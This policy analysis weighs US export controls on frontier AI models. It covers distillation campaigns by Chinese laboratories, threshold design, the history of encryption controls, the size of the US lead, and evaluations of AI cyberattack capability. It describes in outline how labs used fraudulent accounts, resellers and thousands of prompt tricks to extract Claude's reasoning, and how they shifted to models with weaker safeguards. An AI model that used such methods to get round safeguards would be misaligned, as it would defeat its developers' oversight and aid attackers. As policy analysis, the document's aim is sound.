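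OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company's September report named seven laboratories and gave much larger counts.

| Chinese developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
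|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | None | No count | |

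Part of the increase may reflect better detection. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), Anthropic told senators in June that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September figure averages 1.6 million a day for an overlapping period, so either Alibaba sped up sharply or Anthropic initially missed much of the traffic.

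These accusations come from a company that competes with the accused and favors export controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to them, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report. But others describe the same practice. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February letter in which OpenAI told Congress that Chinese companies were using unauthorized resellers and increasingly elaborate ways of turning its models' answers into training data. In September, an advisory from three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named six firms, five of them also on Anthropic's list. It called distillation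 the core of these firms' strategy, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory's details deserve less trust than its main finding, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although both came out later that year.

Nobody knows exactly how much the Chinese laboratories gained from distillation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*) that the gains were "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. That difference of about seven months also includes gains from published research, proven shortcuts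 and stolen secrets, so distillation alone probably accounts for less.

Each prompt looks harmless on its own, so detection depends on patterns. A request for careful data analysis is unremarkable until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing suggested that DeepSeek's accounts were connected, and Anthropic used metadata to trace the requests to individual researchers. Anthropic also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the stolen material less useful. These defenses have had some success. Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity skills and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker.

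Banning accounts does not by itself end a campaign. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 860 per account, a number that a busy programmer's coding agent could also produce. One laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for exposing Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign on those that worked. SenseTime used Claude itself but also bought other users' transcripts from data vendors, and banning its accounts would not have stopped those purchases.

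A complete shutdown may also fail if it comes late or ends early. The three agencies state that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Before then, the public could use Fable 5 for only three days in June and about two weeks in July. If the agencies are right, less than three weeks of public access was enough to take that data. They may be wrong about this, since Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving a model of that class.

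### Which models a rule would cover

The June letter named two products, but a general rule has to define the models it covers, either by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do.

A compute threshold is easier for companies to apply. De Mooy notes that a developer can measure its training compute, knows the figure before training begins and cannot easily hide the hardware. But she regards compute as a way to choose which models to examine, not as a definition of danger. Developers can stay just under the threshold, or improve a finished model with further training that uses little compute.

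Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold set by the January 2025 export control. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The control would probably have missed most of these models, although BIS's method of counting adds some of the compute spent on synthetic data, which might have pushed a few of them above the threshold. The more obvious risk had been that the threshold would soon cover ordinary models.

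Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which would help for a while. If, for illustration, better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. A rule issued now at the lower threshold would therefore begin to miss models of today's ability in early 2029. McCandlish expects progress in algorithms to speed up as AI does more of the research, which would shorten that period.

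A capability threshold avoids this problem because it applies no matter how few resources the developer used, but it still goes out of date as the frontier moves past it. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task they can complete, and warns in the title of one report that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Suppose BIS set its line at the longest task the best models could complete in November 2026, and that this length doubled every four months. A year later, leading models could complete tasks eight times as long, and rivals seven months behind would have crossed the line by the summer of 2027. American companies would then need licenses to export abilities that foreign customers could get elsewhere.

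BIS could not safely schedule increases in a control threshold, because the pace of AI progress changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Capability tests also give a less certain answer than a count of operations, because the results depend on the tools and instructions that testers give the model, and developers learn the results only after training.

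A dispute in late 2026 showed that the industry is far from agreeing on a measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits they would not pass until they could monitor their models better. His proposal concerned the pace of development, but a regulator could use the same measure to decide which models to control.

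Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks such as coding. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity score (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity score, 0.876, but scores 137 on the index. A perplexity limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have restricted GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

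Perplexity would also be hard to standardize as a legal test and open to cheating. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores from different developers are hard to compare because they use different data and split text differently. BIS would need a standard test text, but developers could train on it if it were published and could not check their own models if it were secret. Developers could also cheat in cruder ways. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably worsen its score on ordinary text.

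The most practical definition of a controlled model would combine a compute threshold with a government test. Developers would notify BIS of any model above a low compute threshold, and the test would determine whether the model needed a license. The NSA already has a classified test for voluntary review. BIS would publish the names of the controlled models and review the list every few months. But developers would not know whether a model needed a license until late in the process, and BIS would have to keep the list current, which few agencies do well.

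### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. Until the end of 1996 the State Department treated most encryption products as munitions. It readily approved mass-market software for export only if the secret keys were short, typically 40 bits. This limit was meant to keep exported encryption weak. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so no attacker could try enough keys to break the 128-bit encryption that Americans could use. Netscape offered a weaker version of its web browser abroad than at home.

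Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free encryption program, and people around the world were soon using it. Customs officials investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The rules restricted source code on a disk but not in a printed book, so PGP's supporters printed the code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States.

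Meanwhile, the permitted key lengths became useless. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit Netscape message in about eight days with spare computers. The government raised its limit to 56 bits, at first only for companies that promised to add a way for officials to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

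In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed exports of most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. It also let anyone post encryption source code publicly after notifying the government. By then American companies were losing sales to foreign ones, online commerce needed strong encryption, and more than half the House had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. A federal appeals panel had also ruled for Daniel Bernstein in his dispute with the government over publishing encryption source code.

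Strong encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, with a threshold of 56 bits. Exporters rely on a license exception that requires some of them to submit products for review or file reports. Sales to embargoed countries still need a license. A similar rule for AI models would count as a formal control in this forecast, even if almost every export went ahead.

The controls did have an effect. They didn't stop individual programmers or foreign competitors, but large American companies obeyed them and sold weaker products to foreign customers for most of the decade. In 1996, the international edition of Lotus Notes, a popular office program, even gave the NSA part of each key. In 2015, years after the controls ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit against Americans too.

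### How far frontier models differ

Supporters of controls can fairly reply that encryption was much harder to control. PGP was a small program that ran on a home computer, and a competent programmer could write something similar from published mathematics. Only a few companies have the weights of frontier models, which they keep secret and which no volunteer could recreate from a textbook. These companies are also more like Netscape than Zimmermann, because they have offices and lawyers and would lose a great deal by breaking export rules.

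Frontier models also need a lot of hardware to run. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte model would need 25 of them just to hold the weights. Controls on chips therefore support a control on weights, because a thief who has the file still needs the hardware. But this support is limited, because 25 chips is far below the roughly 750 at which the November 2026 chip rule begins to apply. A state could run a stolen model for its own hackers on a few racks of servers, though it would need far more to offer the model to the public.

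AI models are harder to control than encryption was in one respect. Reading an encrypted message does not teach the recipient how to build the software, but enough answers from a model can help a rival build another. Much of a model's capability can spread this way within months, even if its weights stay secret. A control on closed weights would therefore delay rivals, as the encryption rules did for a while, and its value depends on how much a lead of several months matters.

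### Workable designs

A license requirement for closed weights is the easiest control to run. Few companies would need to apply, and transfers are deliberate and leave records that BIS could audit. A rule covering only China and other embargoed countries would impose almost no burden, but it would also change little, because American developers do not send their frontier weights there. A worldwide requirement would do more, because every copy in a foreign data center is another target for thieves, and BIS could require security measures before the copy left.

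Screening every user by nationality is impractical for a public model but feasible for a restricted one. Commerce partly lifted the June restriction on Mythos 5 using a list of approved organizations, and Anthropic already knew each of its partners. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which suggests that limited release protects a model better than any filter on a public one, although this evidence is limited because attempts may have gone undetected. A rule could also use a list of approved organizations for the few models that developers themselves hold back.

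A rule for public models could require providers to take reasonable care rather than to exclude every prohibited user. Providers would verify the identity and ownership of customers above a set volume of use, require resellers to do the same, and suspend accounts that fail the checks. Anthropic already demands identity checks when it suspects resale or use from China, Russia or Iran. The agencies' advisory also recommends that companies watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity and share evidence with each other. Making these steps compulsory would make access harder for Chinese laboratories and hold careless providers to the same standard as careful ones. It would not keep out a determined laboratory, given how quickly Alibaba replaced its accounts.

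Practical difficulty is thus a strong reason to doubt that BIS will turn the June letter into a permanent rule, but it gives little reason to doubt that BIS could adopt a narrow control on weights by 2028. However, the narrow control would not cover distillation, which causes the largest losses that developers have disclosed. Officials would therefore have to justify a new license requirement mainly by the danger of transfers that companies are not making.

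## The national security argument for controls

Supporters of controls on frontier models argue that these models would help a rival state attack or spy on the United States, and that a license requirement would keep them away from that state. The argument depends on four premises:

- Frontier models give a real military, intelligence or cyber advantage.
- Rivals would get that advantage from American models, not from their own.
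- The American lead is long enough for denial to matter.
- An export control would deny the advantage better than chip controls, safeguards in the model, or a developer's decision to hold the model back.

There is now strong evidence that frontier AI models provide a cyber advantage, but the argument that export controls are the best way to deny adversaries that advantage is much weaker.

### What frontier models can do for an attacker

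*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows systems for office work, management and research, and AISI did not plant a way in. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login. Its only goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account on the research systems.

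GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault ended one other run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models devised new techniques, ran experiments on the hardened services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

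Several test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team was watching. One of Windows' main defenses for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most company networks. But AISI did not give the models a human partner, who might have made them more effective.

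Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

Frontier models have quickly become better at cyberattacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*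 reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

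Models can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects communications. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Halving a 128-bit key strength, for example, cuts an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is within reach of a wealthy state. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. An intelligence service that secretly found such a flaw in a deployed system could forge signatures for years.

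US officials place different emphasis on how urgent this is. On 2 December 2026 the NSA called AI companies' discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It told agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption and to isolate whatever they could not fix at once. A separate statement by the NSA and two other government offices described no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA joined in both statements, and a threat can be significant without being immediate, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presents this as the NSA contradicting the rest of the government.

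The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But those models are now well over a year old, and Anthropic treats its later Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower risk threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. In December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said the agency was tracking the risk that rogue actors would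 use AI to develop such weapons, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, but she gave no evidence in public.

These results support the first premise for cyber operations, because a model that can do days of expert work for $168 lets a state attack far more targets at once. This applies even to China, which already employs many skilled hackers but has a limited number of them. A skeptic could still doubt that this amounts to a strategic advantage, since a model that finds flaws helps a system's owner as much as an intruder, and the HAWK result protected future users. The public evidence on biological weapons remains thin, and an export control aimed at states would do little about a terrorist already in the United States.

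### Whether attackers need American models

The best-documented AI-assisted attacks of 2026 relied mostly on Chinese models. ARTEX, an open-source program that a Chinese engineer released in the summer for authorized security testing, takes a goal in plain language and uses a team of AI agents to carry out the attack. It has no model of its own, so the operator chooses one. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes a 13 November FBI alert that found attackers' own copies of ARTEX most often ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash series. The FBI attributed this to the models' adequate ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing. With this setup, some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

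Tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, support the point about guardrails. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), never refused on ten tasks that required it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

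Chinese models are also cheaper to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal looking for unpatched servers has little reason to pay more for an American model that may refuse the request and whose provider may close the account.

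American models still outperform others on the hardest hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese open-weight model at its release in July, with the best American models. The test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The leading American models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. A state that wanted to break into a well-defended network would therefore have had good reason to prefer an American model.

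Chinese developers and attackers have also worked to reach American models through fake accounts, resellers and distillation. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon recorded ARTEX agents stealing credentials for AI models in October and November, then using the stolen access to run the search for more credentials. Amazon attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China.

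Distillation does not seem to transfer every skill equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks may result from distillation. One plausible reason is that American providers block many requests for attack code, so a rival that trains on their models' outputs gets far fewer examples of it than of ordinary programming. If so, these safeguards already keep rivals from acquiring some of the capabilities that an export control would be meant to protect.

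The premise therefore holds only for abilities that American models have and Chinese models lack. How much a control could protect depends on how long Chinese models continue to lack each ability.

### How far ahead American models are

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a statistical method that educators developed for exams, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

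On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the model had performed roughly as well as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI reached a different result partly because some of its tests were not public, so developers cannot train for them. The models were close on mathematics, all scoring above 90%. DeepSeek scored 44% on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 32% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

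The table shows the official estimates by field. Where the evaluator matched a Chinese model to an American one without giving a gap, the figure is the time between their release dates.

| Chinese model | Evaluator | Abilities tested | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
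| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lead is mostly shorter in cyber than overall, which complicates the national security argument because the evidence of danger is strongest in cyber. The cyber lead has also narrowed. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it warns that its results do not predict whether Chinese developers will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026.

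Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The official assessment a week later was less dramatic and did not estimate the gap with American models in months. On The Last Ones, a test that involves a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this one test. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

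Most estimates from the autumn are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the overall gap at about six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the newer GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It projects that the gap will grow to as much as nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and finding distillation harder. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model recently scored 47 and the best American one 65.

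The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence analysts that put the best Chinese model only 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. But the 3% compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, and a small difference in score can correspond to a long delay. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was within a few points of GPT-5.5 on mathematics but eight months behind overall. The official estimates of six to eight months use more tests, so they are a better guide to the US lead, though the lead in cyber is shorter.

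### What a lead of six to eight months means for a rule

If a rule takes effect 12 months after officials begin drafting it, rivals will by then have matched every model that was already on the market when drafting began. The table shows how many months of the American lead would remain on the rule's first day for models with different release dates.

| Release date of the model | If rivals are 4 months behind | If 6 months behind | If 8 months behind |
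|---|---|---|---|
| When drafting begins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months into drafting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 months into drafting | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| When the rule takes effect | 4 | 6 | 8 |

A slow rule can still protect models that do not exist when officials start writing it, but not those that already do. It would have to describe future models well enough to cover them, and officials would have to keep releasing older ones from control. A rule that named the most dangerous models of December 2026 would be useless by December 2027. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as expecting open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If BIS started drafting now and took a year, foreigners might be able to download models with equivalent abilities before anyone applied for a license.

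A faster rule would help, but even a control that took effect on a model's release day would deny rivals its abilities only for the length of the lead, which is six to eight months. The control would have to slow rivals' progress to deny them those abilities for longer. A control on closed weights would hardly slow Chinese developers, because they do not receive those weights now.

The value of a delay of several months depends on how the United States uses it. AISI calls the gap preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Half a year is long enough to patch many known weaknesses in browsers and operating systems, but not to replace the equipment in every hospital and power plant.

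Others value the lead because they think the United States is in a race, and no lead is obviously long enough for them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better. An official who thinks this way will support a control whether the lead is short or long, either to protect what is left of it or because there is more to protect. The estimates from CAISI and AISI may therefore affect how a rule is designed more than whether one is written.

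### Chip controls, safeguards and holding a model back

Unlike controls on American models, chip controls address China's ability to train good models of its own. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, which argues that China keeps up only with the help of American chips. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it can rent fewer advanced chips in other Asian countries. If that is right, tighter chip rules are already lengthening the American lead.

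Chip controls have limits too. The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 runs on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. The controls also take effect slowly, because companies keep the chips they already have. But restricting chips would still slow Chinese AI more than restricting closed weights.

Unlike both kinds of export control, safeguards depend on what a user asks for, not on who the user is. They let a Canadian lawyer draft a lease and stop an American criminal from writing attack code, neither of which a nationality test would do. But people keep finding ways around them. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to attacks by Chinese and other state-backed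 groups.

Safeguards also hinder defenders. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes for the security company Cisco Talos that restrictive models slow down teams responding to a live attack, while attackers use models without such limits. Cisco sells security products, but the complaint is plausible, since a request to analyze malicious code looks much the same whoever makes it. Giving verified security teams fewer restrictions would reduce this problem.

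An export control could add a second barrier to existing safeguards. If a provider excluded all Chinese customers, an attacker in China would have to evade both the identity check and the filter. The added protection would be modest, since leading American developers already try to exclude those customers.

A broad control would also take the models away from defenders in friendly countries. When Anthropic shut off its two newest models in June 2026, a hospital in Germany could not have used them to check its systems, while an attacker could have kept using a Chinese model. A worldwide control would block access in the months before attackers catch up, when the best models help foreign defenders most. American companies depend on foreign software and suppliers, so some of the harm would reach the United States. In the week before the MI6 chief's speech, an attack that the British prime minister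 called "AI-enabled" had knocked out some services of the UK's welfare department.

A control limited to China and other arms-embargoed countries would avoid nearly all of this harm. A worldwide control would need exceptions broad enough for thousands of foreign companies, utilities and public bodies, and US officials would have to approve them quickly.

Developers can also restrict access to a model themselves. Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5 kept it from Chinese customers and from most American criminals. Such restrictions may become more common. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

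If AI companies keep their most capable models for internal use, a license requirement for foreign users would have no effect on those models. A license requirement for sending weights abroad would also have little effect, unless a company ran its internal models in foreign data centers. Export controls would mainly affect the companies' foreign staff. Theft would be the main remaining way for outsiders to get the models, and the public would know little about the ones most worth stealing.

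Holding back a model is voluntary, though, and a company under financial pressure can reverse that decision. A statute or rule could hold every developer to the same standard. This is a good argument for binding rules on the release of dangerous models, but such rules would apply to American users too, so they would not be export controls.

An export control has a clear advantage over the alternatives only when a developer wants to copy the weights of a dangerous model to a foreign data center or sell them to a foreign customer. A recipient who wants to remove the model's safeguards can do so, chip controls do not prevent the transfer, and the developer has already decided against holding the model back. The security case is therefore good for a narrow, precautionary control on weights but poor for a broad control on access.

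### Events that could turn the argument into a rule

Governments often act on a security argument only after something has gone wrong. Three kinds of event could have that effect here.

#### A confirmed theft of weights

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. The closest case is the mass distillation of American models by Chinese developers. US security agencies responded with an advisory in September 2026. According to the Business Times, Chinese models face growing regulatory scrutiny and possible bans following accusations of distillation.

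A theft would be more shocking, because the thief would have the whole model. After the recent cryptography discoveries, Philip Reiner of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that AI companies should secure their models "like the national security assets they've become." Officials would probably first sanction the thief and impose security requirements on laboratories. They might also require export licenses for model weights, since a public list of controlled models would help justify the security requirements and BIS could reuse the text of its 2025 rule. Such a rule would be much more likely if the weights were stolen from a data center abroad, because export conditions could have prevented the theft.

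#### A major attack traced to an American model

The autumn of 2026 partly tested whether AI-assisted attacks lead to controls on models. Attacks rose sharply but did not lead to any. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 publicly visible ARTEX control panels. In one group of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people.

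American agencies appear to have been victims too. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* summarizes a New York Times report that hackers with suspected links to China used ARTEX against FBI and Agriculture Department systems. Intruders also entered an unclassified CIA system. President Trump played the matter down, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." The FBI has not publicly connected ARTEX to these breaches, and China denies involvement.

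The US government concentrated on defense, with measures that do not restrict AI models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers were increasingly using AI tools. The FBI began a 90-day campaign to help organizations withstand fast intrusions (Otto (2026), in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). In early December, the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks and recommended that organizations contain intruders automatically but have people approve payments (Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

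Officials who blamed models for the AI attacks blamed Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did so without giving evidence. If Chinese models are the problem, US export controls would not fix it, and the more obvious response is to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States.

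The reaction would probably be different if investigators showed that a foreign state had used Claude or GPT to shut down an American pipeline or hospital system. Such a case would counter two of the strongest objections to controls: that attackers can manage without American models and that safeguards are enough. Commerce would still probably start with a letter to the developer. A published rule would be more likely if the attackers had used models from several companies, or if the developer had ignored warnings and the public demanded a lasting response.

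#### A large rise in capability

Several large jumps in AI capability have already happened in 2026, and they provide the best record of how the US government responds. After Kimi K3 appeared, CAISI and its British counterpart tested it and published the results within a week. After the recent advances in cryptography, the NSA told agencies to upgrade their systems. In June, Commerce restricted two new American models, but only after Amazon reported a way around one model's safeguards.

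Commerce is not known to have restricted either Astra model, even though OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest cyber risk level. AISI has since shown that both models can defeat a hardened network when their safeguards are off. Officials seem willing to let the public use a very dangerous model as long as they trust its safeguards, so a jump in capability alone is unlikely to produce a rule. A jump followed by a public safeguard failure would be closer to what happened in June, and a second such failure would make it harder for Commerce to treat each case as an exception.

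## Which companies and allies resist controls, and which accept them

Companies with a stake in AI exports want different things. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the weights private, while Meta gives weights away. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that models run on, and Nvidia sells the chips inside them. A license requirement could therefore cost one of these companies billions of dollars and another nothing. Much of the industry's opposition to AI export controls has been about chips, so it is a poor guide to how companies would react to a rule on models alone.

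### The campaign against the January 2025 rule

The best-documented fight is over the January 2025 rule, which controlled chips and weights together. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports the first objections. Jason Oxman heads the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for software and AI companies. He warned that worldwide controls on computing tools would fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. He also complained that officials had rushed the rule without properly consulting companies, and asked the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, objected that the rule would control hardware already common in gaming PCs and do nothing for US security. Neither man mentioned model weights in the remarks FedScoop quotes.

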